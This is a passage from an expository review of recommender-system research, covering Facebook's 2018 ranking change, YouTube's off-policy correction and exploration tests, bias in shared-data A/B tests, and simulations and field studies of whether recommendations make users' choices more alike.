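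Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some had been growing for decades before social media existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported that the company also said the change favoured posts that inspire interaction, as its name implied. Neither point addresses the narrower complaint that publishers and political parties had learned to write for the new ranking weights. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, came closer to conceding this when he told the Wall Street Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization.

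The company did change some of the weights. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for expected resharing on civic and health posts, but Zuckerberg declined to extend the change to all posts if it would reduce engagement, according to the documents. By October it had also cut the value of an angry reaction from five points to zero.

### Evidence from outside the company

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that in the first half of 2019 local Republican parties in the United States got twice as many shares as local Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more often. The gap opened in autumn 2018, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). Reuning and colleagues say only that the gap may be linked to Facebook's ranking change.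 They counted how people responded to posts, so their result doesn't show that either party changed how it wrote its posts.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) comes nearer to measuring supply. The researchers collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and compared the political share of those posts with a forecast based on earlier years. In the first year after January 2018, the share was 15.5% above the forecast, and over four years it was 22.1% above, though the number of political posts barely changed. These increases are relative, so a 15.5% increase would raise a share of 18% to about 21%.

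Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data count the posts that pages published, whether or not the feed showed them to anyone. If the estimates are right, they fit better with pages publishing fewer non-political posts once those stopped reaching readers. But the forecast can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other events after January 2018, including Facebook's other adjustments. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a change against "engagement bait" in December 2017 and another favouring trusted news sources a week after Zuckerberg's announcement.

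Better evidence that publishers adapt comes from Facebook's later reduction of political content in the feed, which it announced on 19 July 2022. The working paper *Platforms as Editors* (Shen 2025) compares how American newspapers headlined the same article on Facebook and in print. Shen scored each headline's political slant by how much more often one party than the other used the headline's phrases in Congress. The print headline is a control, because Facebook's ranking gives editors no reason to change it.

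Each extra point of slant in print went with a gap between the two headlines of 0.71 points in the three weeks before the announcement and 0.41 points in the three weeks after. Shen also found a significant drop in a two-week window. The emotional tone of headlines and the number of posts didn't change, and the same test on dates without an announcement showed no significant effect. Views per post fell by about 27%, but the rate at which viewers commented or shared stayed about the same. Readers therefore seem to have responded as before while editors changed what they wrote, so the data changed with no sign that preferences had shifted.

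A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less slant. Shen's other regressions indicate that when the print headline was slanted, the Facebook version became more like it, and so more slanted relative to headlines on other stories. Editors seem to have rewritten headlines less once Facebook rewarded them less for it. Shen also estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online, but that figure depends on a detailed model of how readers, Facebook and editors make choices.

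Publishers can also respond to a ranking change in ways the platform wants. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) studied German newspapers after Facebook changed its ranking to favour quality news in December 2013 and August 2014. Afterwards, the political viewpoints within each newspaper's posts became less concentrated.

### Users respond in seconds, suppliers in weeks

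Advertisers and publishers respond more slowly than users. A user clicks or scrolls on within seconds, and a system like Monolith can train on that response within minutes. An advertiser has to see enough results to judge a new price, and an editor has to notice which posts are spreading. Shen detected a response within two weeks of a public announcement, and Peretti complained months after the 2018 change. A test that lasts a few days will therefore record how users react to existing ads and posts but miss most of how suppliers respond. Creators may respond just as slowly to exploration, by uploading more once new videos find an audience.

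A longer test won't necessarily show how publishers will adapt, because they write the same posts for users in the test and control groups. Suppose Facebook tests a ranking that gives argumentative posts 50% more views, and applies it to 1% of users. A publisher's argumentative posts then gain about 0.5% more views overall, too little for an editor to notice. When Facebook launches the ranking for everyone, the gain is 50%, and the publisher has a reason to produce more of them.

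Propensity weighting can't fill the gap either, because a post that a publisher would write only under the new ranking isn't in the old log. The same problem arises with item B when the site never showed it. To observe how publishers respond, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole market, such as one country or language, and track for months what publishers there produce while the ranking elsewhere stays the same.

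## Google's experiments on exploration and shared training data

Microsoft's engineers reweighted Bing's randomized log to estimate how another policy would have performed. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) explains how YouTube used similar weights to train a new policy. This policy is one of many models that propose videos for YouTube's homepage and the panel beside a playing video. YouTube trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

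REINFORCE needs on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version of the model being trained. YouTube didn't have such data, because its engineers collected feedback every few hours and updated the model many times between releases, and much of the log came from other recommenders on the site. They needed to correct for the fact that earlier policies had chosen the videos in the log.

### Correcting a log that earlier policies produced

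Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of ten items. Item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on up to 10, but the old policy shows item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the new policy shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It therefore shows the best and worst items equally often, about 4.5% of the time each, and shows items 4 to 7 more than half the time. The average reward rises from 4 to only 5.5. With the correction, the new policy learns to show item 10 every time.

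On the real site, the engineers couldn't log propensities, because they didn't control many of the other recommenders and some of those made no random choices. Instead, they trained a second output of the network to estimate how often the mixture of old policies would show each video. They also capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, possibly because the model had learned too much from a few videos that did well by chance.

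In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of proposals that came from outside the most-proposed videos. Without it, the model tended to propose a video because earlier models had proposed it often, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "rich get richer". Viewing time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The corrected model still concentrated on the single best video, although a page has room for many. The engineers then changed the training to stop promoting a video once it was likely to make the page, which raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added together, because each test started from the system that the previous one had improved. Engineers still use the correction to offset another policy's influence on the training data, as in *Session-Level Optimization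 for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), where the recommender can learn only from another policy's log.

Weighting cannot supply data on videos that the old policies never showed, so the YouTube engineers also tested exploration. Their model sampled some of its proposals from a larger set of promising videos instead of taking only the top ones. The sampling itself made no significant difference to viewing time. To test whether the resulting data were useful, the engineers put 90% of users in a common pool and 5% in each of two test groups. Each group's model trained on data from the common pool and its own group, and only one group's data included exploration. Viewing time rose by 0.07% in that group.

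### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once every user contributed exploratory data. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, designed experiments to measure such gains before a full launch. The Google and Google DeepMind team ran them on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users. Their simplest exploring system reserved slots for new videos and for older ones with few positive interactions, and filled them with videos similar to what the user had watched before.

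An ordinary A/B test divides only the users, so both groups get recommendations from the same corpus, which is all the videos on the platform. If exploration helps a new video find an audience, the model can recommend that video to the control group too. Control users then benefit from the exploration without being shown the exploratory recommendations.

The trials are also spread across too many videos. If exploration by all users would give each new video 100 trial showings, exploration by 5% of users across the whole corpus gives each about five, which may be too few for the model to learn whether people like it. Users in the exploring group still see more videos whose appeal is uncertain, so the test measures the short-term harm of exploration and misses most of the benefit.

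Su and colleagues fix both problems with a user-corpus co-diverted test, which divides the videos as well as the users. If 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, each video in the test gets the same 100 trials as it would after a full launch. Users get recommendations only from their own group's videos, so a video that succeeds through exploration can't reach the control group. The researchers often keep all of a creator's videos in the same group, because one video's success could otherwise help the creator's videos in the other group.

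The researchers needed a measure that didn't count the trial showings themselves as success. A video leaves exploration once it has received a set number of positive interactions, and only later interactions count. The discoverable corpus at X and Y is the number of videos that receive more than X positive interactions within a period Y after leaving exploration. For example, a video that leaves exploration on Monday and receives 130 positive interactions over the next seven days counts towards the seven-day total at a threshold of 100 but not at 1,000.

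| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration more than doubled the number of videos with modest early success. The number reaching the higher thresholds rose by about 50%, which is more informative because it means some videos the old system would have neglected could attract very large audiences. The distribution of successes above 10,000 interactions was also similar in the two groups, so exploration didn't only add minor hits. Some videos probably lost attention to the new successes, since people have limited time to watch, but the measure doesn't show which ones.

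The gap between the groups widened over time. Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploring group were producing more videos that succeeded. Creators had therefore begun to respond to the ranking, which the test could detect because it divided videos as well as users. The researchers leave the details for later work, so we don't know how much of the increase came from creators' responses and how much from the system finding videos they would have made anyway.

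### From a larger catalogue to more satisfied users

The next experiment tested whether users benefit from a larger discoverable corpus. For four weeks, Su and colleagues hid a random fraction of the videos from one group of users and hid none from another. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared from the whole platform. To make up for the loss, they had the first-stage models propose more candidates. With 20% of the videos hidden, for example, a model that normally proposed 100 candidates would propose 125, leaving about 100 for the ranking model to score.

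They measured the number of satisfied daily active users, meaning people who used the platform that day and had satisfying interactions, as predicted from satisfaction surveys. This number fell significantly at every level of removal, and the losses grew over the four weeks. The number of satisfied users rose roughly linearly with the size of the discoverable corpus. Su and colleagues infer that enlarging the corpus would help users, though they warn that the relation may be linear only over a certain range and that the benefit may level off.

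This inference has a weakness, because exploration adds unproven videos, while hiding videos at random removes established favourites along with obscure ones. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a closer test at the image-sharing site Pinterest. The engineers removed fresh content from one group's recommendations and an equal amount of randomly chosen content from the other's. Over the long term, fresh content's benefit to user retention outweighed the short-term drawbacks of exploring it.

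Su and colleagues then tried the neural linear bandit, which doesn't need reserved slots. It estimates how likely a user is to finish each video and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random value from the resulting range and ranks the videos by their draws. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance that a user will finish one video, with almost no uncertainty, and a 45% chance for a new video, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The draw for the new video will exceed 50% about 31% of the time, so the system will sometimes rank it first and collect data that reduce the uncertainty.

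The calculation uses φ, a list of 128 numbers that the last layer of the network computes for each pairing of a user and a video:

variance = σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here σ² sets the noise level, and the matrix Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over the training examples, plus a tiny constant for stability. The variance is small if the model has already trained on many pairings with a similar φ. If φ were a single number equal to 1, the variance would be roughly σ² divided by the number of examples, so the standard deviation after 1,000 examples would be a tenth of its value after ten. On the real platform, uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos but hardly varied with how active the user was.

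In a co-diverted test with 5% of users and videos in each group, the bandit increased the number of videos passing 100 positive interactions within seven days by 5.33%, and the number passing 1,000 by 5.66%. These gains are much smaller than those from the reserved slots. But in a six-week test that divided only the users, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Positive interactions with fresh videos also increased by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age.

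Su and colleagues suggest that the bandit helped users discover new interests. But the rise in topics could reflect what users were shown, and the rise in satisfied users could come from serving existing tastes better or from a change in who was using the platform. The results show that exploration changes which videos reach an audience, but they provide no evidence that users' preferences shifted.

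Another experiment shows that exploration also improves the training data. Su and colleagues trained one model on data from an exploring system and another on data from a non-exploring one, then used both in the same non-exploring system so that only their training data differed. The model trained on exploratory data had lower uncertainty and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

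### When two algorithms learn from each other's data

A/B tests of recommendation algorithms often retrain both algorithms on pooled data from both groups. The control algorithm then learns from recommendations it would never have made. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

Take items A and B again, with click rates of 10% and 12%. A greedy algorithm is stuck on A. An exploring algorithm picks an item at random one time in ten and otherwise shows the item with the higher click rate so far. If each trains only on its own data, the greedy algorithm gets clicks 10% of the time. The explorer settles on B and gets clicks 11.9% of the time rather than 12%, because half of its random showings go to A.

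Now suppose the site compares the two algorithms in an A/B test with a shared log. The explorer's data show that B is better, so the greedy algorithm switches to B and gets 12%. In the test, the greedy algorithm finishes 0.1 points ahead, although it would be 1.9 points behind on its own. If the site launched the greedy algorithm for everyone, it could keep showing B, but it would risk getting stuck again whenever new items arrived.

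Brennan and colleagues express this in a simple model. A user's data improve recommendations for similar users by γ₀ if the old algorithm served that user, and by γ₁ if the new one did. If both algorithms benefit equally from the same data, an ordinary test overstates the new algorithm's advantage in proportion to γ₀ − γ₁. If the new algorithm explores more, γ₁ is larger than γ₀, so the test understates its advantage.

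In a test on a large, live global recommender, engineers boosted recently published content in a quarter of the countries. Brennan and colleagues found that people in control countries also watched more recent content, especially if they normally watched the same things as people in treated countries. This is what we would expect if data leaked between countries. Among treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference.

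The researchers acknowledge that comparing each country before and during the test isn't rigorous proof. Creators may also have responded to the boost by publishing more, and similar control countries would have seen some of the extra content. Still, the result is a reason for caution about tests that change the ranking in whole countries, because training a shared model on data from all of them links even separate countries.

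### Ways to separate the data, and their costs

A data-diverted test trains each algorithm only on data from its own users, as in Su and colleagues' comparison of training data. The smaller datasets can weaken both algorithms, and if they weaken one more than the other, they bias the test in a new way. The co-diverted test divides the items too, so each algorithm has less data and fewer videos to choose from. A cluster-randomized test assigns whole groups of similar users to the same algorithm, as the country test did. Both algorithms can then use all the data, but some still leaks between groups, and the estimates are less precise because there are fewer groups than users.

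Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes weighting the shared data instead of dividing them. A separate model estimates the probability that each record came from the treatment group or the control group. For example, if half the users are in each group but 80% of the records for long videos come from the treatment group, each of those records has a weight of 1.6 (0.8/0.5) in training the treatment algorithm and 0.4 (0.2/0.5) in training the control. This method uses all the data, but it works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate.

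| Design | How it limits sharing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each algorithm trains on its own users' data | Less training data |
| User-corpus co-diverted | Divides both users and items | Less training data and fewer items |
| Cluster-randomized | Keeps similar users in the same group | Some leakage and less precise estimates |
| Weighted training | Reweights the shared data for each algorithm | Depends on accurate probability estimates |

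Brennan and colleagues compared the first three designs in the table with an ordinary test, using a simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users would take up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three designs reduced the error. With the settings they highlight, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but the ranking changed with how strongly users favoured highly recommended items.

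Other platforms have since adopted co-diverted tests. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) describes a test in which a new exploration method increased the number of recommendable items by 10% while making fewer exploratory recommendations. At the video app Kwai, engineers split both creators and users into groups, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025). The number of creators uploading each day rose too slowly to measure in a single experiment, so the engineers ran a longer one that combined several changes.

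Pinterest's engineers evaluated the design and raised three objections in *PinEqualizer*. Dividing the content consistently across all the company's products would cost too much. A test on a small share of the content can't accurately measure how users would respond to all of it. Because users have less to choose from during the test, the company can't run many such tests at once. For routine decisions, the engineers use an ordinary test of users and a separate measure of how many new items succeed after exploration.

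### When a shared-data test still picks the better algorithm

A company may only need a test to show which algorithm is better, even if the test gets the size of the difference wrong. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when a test can still identify the better algorithm. They measure performance by regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best item. In their model, two users arrive at each step, one for each algorithm, and both algorithms learn from all past results.

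A test in which two algorithms share training data can pick the wrong winner if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, because in some runs it settles permanently on a poor item. When it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing, though only logarithmically with the number of users, because it keeps running trials that benefit both. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in a long enough test.

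If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still ranks the two algorithms correctly. An algorithm that makes too many random choices keeps making them regardless of the data it receives. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of exploration algorithms.

Since engineers may not know which problem they have, Li and colleagues propose a check that can be done during the usual gradual launch of a new algorithm. As the apparently better algorithm serves more users, the average result across all users should improve. If the average gets worse, the algorithm may have depended on the other algorithm's exploration. In their simulation, however, the overall loss rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm served about 96% of users, so a company that stopped increasing its share at 50% could miss the problem.

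The analysis assumes that all users have the same preferences. In a highly personalized system, one user's data would affect other users' recommendations less, so the bias might be smaller. The analysis also keeps preferences fixed, so the test can pick the wrong algorithm even when no user's preferences change.

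## Do users become more alike? Simulations, sales and listening data

Google's experiments showed that exploration helps more videos find an audience, but not whether users spread out across the wider selection or concentrate on the same few hits. Much of the evidence for homogenization, the growing similarity of different users' choices, comes from simulations. The advantage of a simulation over a click log is that the researchers know exactly what each user likes, because they set those preferences themselves.

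### One hundred simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users. Each user has a fixed list of 20 numbers describing their tastes, and each item has a matching list of attributes. The two lists determine the item's utility, which is how much that user would benefit from it on a scale from 0 to 1. Before choosing an item, users know about 98% of its utility, while the company running the site knows none of it.

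At every step ten new items arrive, and each user picks one they haven't had before, choosing the item with the highest known utility after the discount for rank described earlier. Suppose the system lists a comedy first and a thriller third, and Ann would get a utility of 0.4 from the comedy and 0.6 from the thriller. The discount for third place multiplies the thriller's utility by about 0.42, reducing it to 0.25, so Ann picks the comedy. Ben would rather have a western, but the system lists the comedy first for him too, and he picks it for the same reason. Ann's and Ben's viewing is now more alike and both are worse off, though their tastes haven't changed.

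Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders:

- Popularity ranks items by how many users have already chosen them.
- Content filtering matches the known attributes of items to a profile of each user.
- Matrix factorization works out the traits of both users and items from past choices.
- Social filtering relies on the choices of a user's friends.
- Random puts the items in random order.
- Ideal ranks items by their true utility, which a real company could not do.

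Chaney and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both users have chosen by the number at least one has chosen. If two users have each chosen five items and share two, they have chosen eight different items between them, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should end up with some of the same things. They therefore subtracted the index the same two users would have had with ideal recommendations. If those users would have shared one item out of nine, the ideal index is 0.11 and the excess is 0.14. The subtraction also helps remove an effect of time, since two people choosing from a limited catalogue tend to overlap more as their histories grow.

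### Training once and training repeatedly

In the first version of the experiment, users spent 50 steps choosing from new items in random order. The recommender then trained once on those choices and recommended items to the same users for another 50 steps. Similarity rose slightly above the ideal level soon after training and then returned to it. One likely reason for the return is that the recommender's top suggestions ran out, since it could suggest only items from the first 50 steps and users never took the same item twice.

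In the second version, the recommender trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. This time the excess similarity kept growing under all four recommenders that learn from behaviour, without a matching gain in utility. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the person the recommender's own model rated most similar. When they paired users at random instead, popularity produced the most excess similarity and content filtering the least, with the other two in between.

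Users who lost more utility relative to ideal recommendations generally also had more excess similarity to their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may fare worst, because a model that describes everyone by a few traits represents them poorly.

The two versions differ in more than how many times they trained, however. The recommender that trained repeatedly also started with a fifth as much data from before it began influencing users, and it served users for almost twice as long. Either difference could account for some of the extra similarity.

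The simulation keeps tastes and utilities fixed, so the homogenization it produces is only in behaviour and can't be evidence that preferences shift. It does show that users can become more alike, and be worse off as a result, even when their preferences don't change.

### A replication that needed guesswork

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (*T-RECS*, 2021) rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' experiment with their own open-source package for simulating recommenders. They ran 400 trials of each recommender, while the original averaged over ten. They found broadly the same pattern, with mild homogenization when the recommender was trained once and much more when it was retrained repeatedly. The random recommender left users about as similar as the ideal one did.

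Lucherini and colleagues worked from the published description, which left many details open. They couldn't tell whether a new item that a user had passed over might appear again later. The length of the simulation was also unclear, because Chaney and colleagues mention 1,000 intervals but their two schedules each add up to 100 steps. Lucherini and colleagues ruled out many possible versions and chose the one whose results were closest to the original. The replication therefore confirms that a reasonable reading of the model produces the pattern, but we don't know how many equally reasonable readings would not.

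Lucherini and colleagues then added creators who shift their output towards whatever users chose from them in the last step. Each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one. The Jaccard index does not capture such changes in content. Suppose one viewer watches only a cookery channel, another watches only a travel channel, and both channels drift towards videos about street food. The two viewers still have no video in common, so their index stays at zero even though the content they watch becomes more alike.

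To get around this, Lucherini and colleagues measured the distance between the average attributes of the items each pair of users had chosen. The distance grew more than it would have with ideal recommendations. They interpret this as homogenization, but a growing distance would normally mean that users were moving apart, so this result is hard to rely on.

### Does the loop cause the similarity?

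Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one, but a recommender can fall short of the ideal for reasons unrelated to its training data, such as an overly simple model of its users. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, separate the two explanations by changing the source of the training data.

They describe how a loop could make two different people look the same. One person likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. The system then recommends more drama and gets more high ratings. It never collects ratings for horror or science fiction, so it treats the two people as having identical tastes.

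Their correction resembles the propensity weighting Microsoft and YouTube used, applied each time the model retrains. Ordinary weighting fails on a site that never recommends the same item to a user twice, because the probability of a repeat is zero. Krauth and colleagues instead use the rating the user gave when the item did appear. This assumes the user would have given the same rating at any other time, so the basic method also assumes that preferences don't shift, although they describe how to extend it to changing tastes.

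In a test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 1.90.

Krauth and colleagues tested how the feedback loop affects similarity by running matrix factorization in three forms. The first trained on responses to its own recommendations, the second did the same with the correction, and the third trained on ratings of randomly chosen items. The third had no feedback loop in its training data, but it still recommended its best guesses, unlike the random recommender in Chaney and colleagues' study.

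In a simulation based on film ratings from the website MovieLens, the loop made users' recommendations more alike than training on random data did, and the correction reduced the similarity. But in a version of Chaney and colleagues' own simulation, the model trained on random data and the corrected model both gave users more similar recommendations than the model in the loop.

Krauth and colleagues conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the loop. Matrix factorization describes each user with a few numbers, so it can give two people similar recommendations even when it learned about both from unbiased data. This result doesn't directly contradict that of Chaney and colleagues, because Krauth and colleagues compared the items that the system recommended, while Chaney and colleagues compared the items that users chose. But it means that similarity above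 the ideal level is not enough to show that a feedback loop caused it, even in the simulation that made the effect well known.

### More variety for each shopper, less across the shop

So far the question has been how much users overlap. Two related measures are individual diversity, the variety within one person's consumption, and collective diversity, the variety across everyone's consumption taken together. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed that a recommender can increase the first while reducing the second, because it can introduce each person to something new but introduce everyone to the same thing. The reverse is possible too, as in this example with four people:

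| What each person plays | Different items per person | Share of all plays going to the top item | Jaccard index for any two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own favourite, twice | 1 | 25% | 0 |
| Their own favourite and one shared hit | 2 | 50% | 0.33 |
| The same three hits | 3 | 33% | 1 |
| Two items in their own niche | 2 | 12.5% | 0 |

From the first row to the second, each person's listening becomes more varied, but plays concentrate on one hit. From the third row to the fourth, each person's listening becomes less varied, but plays spread more widely.

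Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, looked for these patterns using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. They took the dates and sizes of purchases from the real data and simulated what people bought over two years, retraining the recommender every month. Each "item" is one of 1,561 product categories, such as coffee or vitamins.

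For each purchase, a simulated customer has a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of picking from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the customer picks from a set that is 40% popular items, 40% items they have often bought before, and 20% items new to them.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to one item. As the adoption rate rose from zero to 100%, individuals' purchases became more diverse on average, with the average individual Gini falling by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the change, while the lightest buyers' purchases hardly changed. Collective diversity, however, fell under most recommenders, by up to 28%.

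Whether customers became more alike depended on the algorithm. The average Jaccard index rose by as much as 110% under LightGCN, which at full adoption recommended only the 20 most popular items. Under NeuMF, another neural network, it fell by up to 33%. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender and kept collective diversity close to its original level, so in this simulation good predictions didn't require users to become more alike.

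### The end of the simulation and the path to it

Four months later the same group reconsidered the gain in individual diversity. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, who had listened to 9,254 artists between them. They tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

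At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had more individual diversity under every recommender. On Amazon the differences were small, and some recommenders slightly reduced individual diversity at intermediate adoption rates. The 2025 simulation had found clearer gains in data from the same collection. The two studies kept different sets of customers and used different amounts of history at each retraining, so the size of the effect may depend on choices like these.

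Demand on Amazon became much more concentrated than demand on Last.fm. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini for Amazon rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. Three recommenders more than doubled the similarity between Amazon customers, but none raised similarity on Last.fm by more than about 15%. Last.fm users have far more items to choose from, so their choices are less likely to overlap.

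Barlacchi and colleagues then held the adoption rate fixed and followed each community from month to month. At every rate, in both datasets, individual diversity fell over time. These invented Gini values show how both findings can be true:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | Individual Gini after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the last column, people who follow more recommendations have more diverse consumption, but in both rows consumption becomes less diverse over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain seen at the end is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

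The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. Comparing two adoption rates on the same date isolates the effect of following recommendations, but tracking one community over time doesn't, because diversity might have fallen anyway. Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline for all adoption rates, and the rates they simulated include zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. The recommender can't have caused a decline at that rate. The rule for independent choices could easily have caused it, since 80% of the items that customers consider are already popular or familiar to them.

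The measure may also add to the decline. Suppose a listener plays artist A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. After one play, her history contains a single artist and her Gini is 0. After ten plays, with counts of 7, 2 and 1, it is 0.4, although her habits haven't changed. Each simulation starts with several months of history, which would weaken this effect but might not remove it.

The individual Gini also leaves out items that a person has never bought. Someone who buys coffee five times and soap five times scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. Someone who buys coffee five times and five other products once each scores 0.33, which counts as less diverse, despite buying three times as many different products. Barlacchi and colleagues make a related point about SpectralCF on Last.fm, where individual Gini fell because listeners divided their plays more evenly among artists they already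 knew.

The evidence on similarity is firmer, at least for Amazon. Customers grew more similar over time at every adoption rate, but they were consistently more similar where people followed more recommendations. The recommender therefore made customers more similar than they would have been without it. On Last.fm, similarity barely changed over the two years.

### Real shoppers and listeners

Barlacchi and colleagues saw their 2025 results as confirming an earlier field experiment. Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity* (2017) analysed a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer used collaborative filtering, the method behind lists of what other customers also bought. Sales diversity was lower with these recommendations than with none, and the effect was larger when the algorithm learned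 from purchases than when it learned from product views, possibly because shoppers view many more products than they buy, so views give the algorithm more information about less popular products.

According to Barlacchi and colleagues, the retailer's recommendations also increased individual diversity. The change from the first row to the second in the table of four people shows this combination, which most of the recommenders in their simulation also produced.

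An experiment at the music service Spotify found the opposite combination. Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, recommended podcasts to two groups of users. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of similar demographics, while the treatment group saw podcasts chosen to suit their music listening. The personalized recommendations led people to stream more podcasts. They also reduced the diversity of each person's streams and increased diversity across all users, like the move from the third row to the fourth.

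The two experiments had different baselines, which may explain most of the conflict. The retailer compared recommendations with none at all. Spotify compared personalized recommendations with popular ones, and in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, recommending popular items made random pairs of users most alike. Almost any personalized system would make users less alike than that. A popular list may also mix comedy, news and crime, while a personalized list stays closer to what one person already likes. The same algorithm could therefore reduce collective diversity compared with no recommendations and increase it compared with a popular list.

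Measured diversity also depends on what is counted. Holtz and colleagues looked at the diversity of podcast categories. A listener who replaces one comedy podcast with five has more variety if we count podcasts, but not if we count categories. People also use shops and music services differently, since someone may play a favourite song every day but rarely needs a new kettle.

Barlacchi and colleagues cite two other field studies as evidence that recommendations narrow what individuals choose. They cite a 2020 study of Spotify by Ashton Anderson and co-authors for a decline in listening diversity over time, and a 2024 field experiment on customer search by Yitong Wang and co-authors for a shift towards more homogeneous sets of items. To blame the recommender for the decline in listening diversity, as for the simulated decline, we would need to know how diversity changed among similar listeners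 who didn't use it.

### Listening outside the recommendations

In principle, field data could also show a change in what people want, which most of these simulations exclude. Holtz and colleagues found some evidence that the personalized recommendations affected streams in parts of Spotify's app outside the experiment. They suggest that such recommendations can influence what people listen to on their own.

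This is more than the simplest kind of exposure effect, because people listened to different things even where the experiment hadn't changed what they saw. But someone who discovers a gardening podcast through a recommendation may later search for the next episode without liking gardening any more than before. Other parts of the app might also have learned from the new streams and changed their own suggestions, just as shared training data carries effects between the groups of an A/B test. Randomly filled slots, as described earlier, would better test whether preferences shifted.

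The retailer switched recommendations on and off, and Spotify changed how it chose them, but neither tested the feedback loop itself by comparing a model that learned from its own recommendations with one that didn't. Google's data-diverted tests come closer, because they serve users with two models that differ only in their training data. Engineers could train one model on responses to its own recommendations and the other on an equal number of responses to randomly chosen items, then measure the similarity between users in each group after several months. Any extra similarity in the first group would come from the loop. Krauth and colleagues could make this comparison only in simulation.

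## Simulated recommenders that gain by changing their users

Chaney and colleagues kept their simulated users' tastes fixed, so their recommenders could change only what users chose. To study whether training rewards a recommender for changing users' tastes, researchers need simulated users whose tastes can change. They also have to decide how those tastes change, which largely determines what a recommender can gain.

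### A news site whose readers change

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has an interest score for every type of article and a loyalty score that determines how often its members visit. At each step one reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article.

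Showing an article raises the reader type's interest in that topic by 0.003. The program then rescales the ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which leaves less interest for the other topics. Showing the article also raises the type's loyalty by 0.03 times its interest in the topic.

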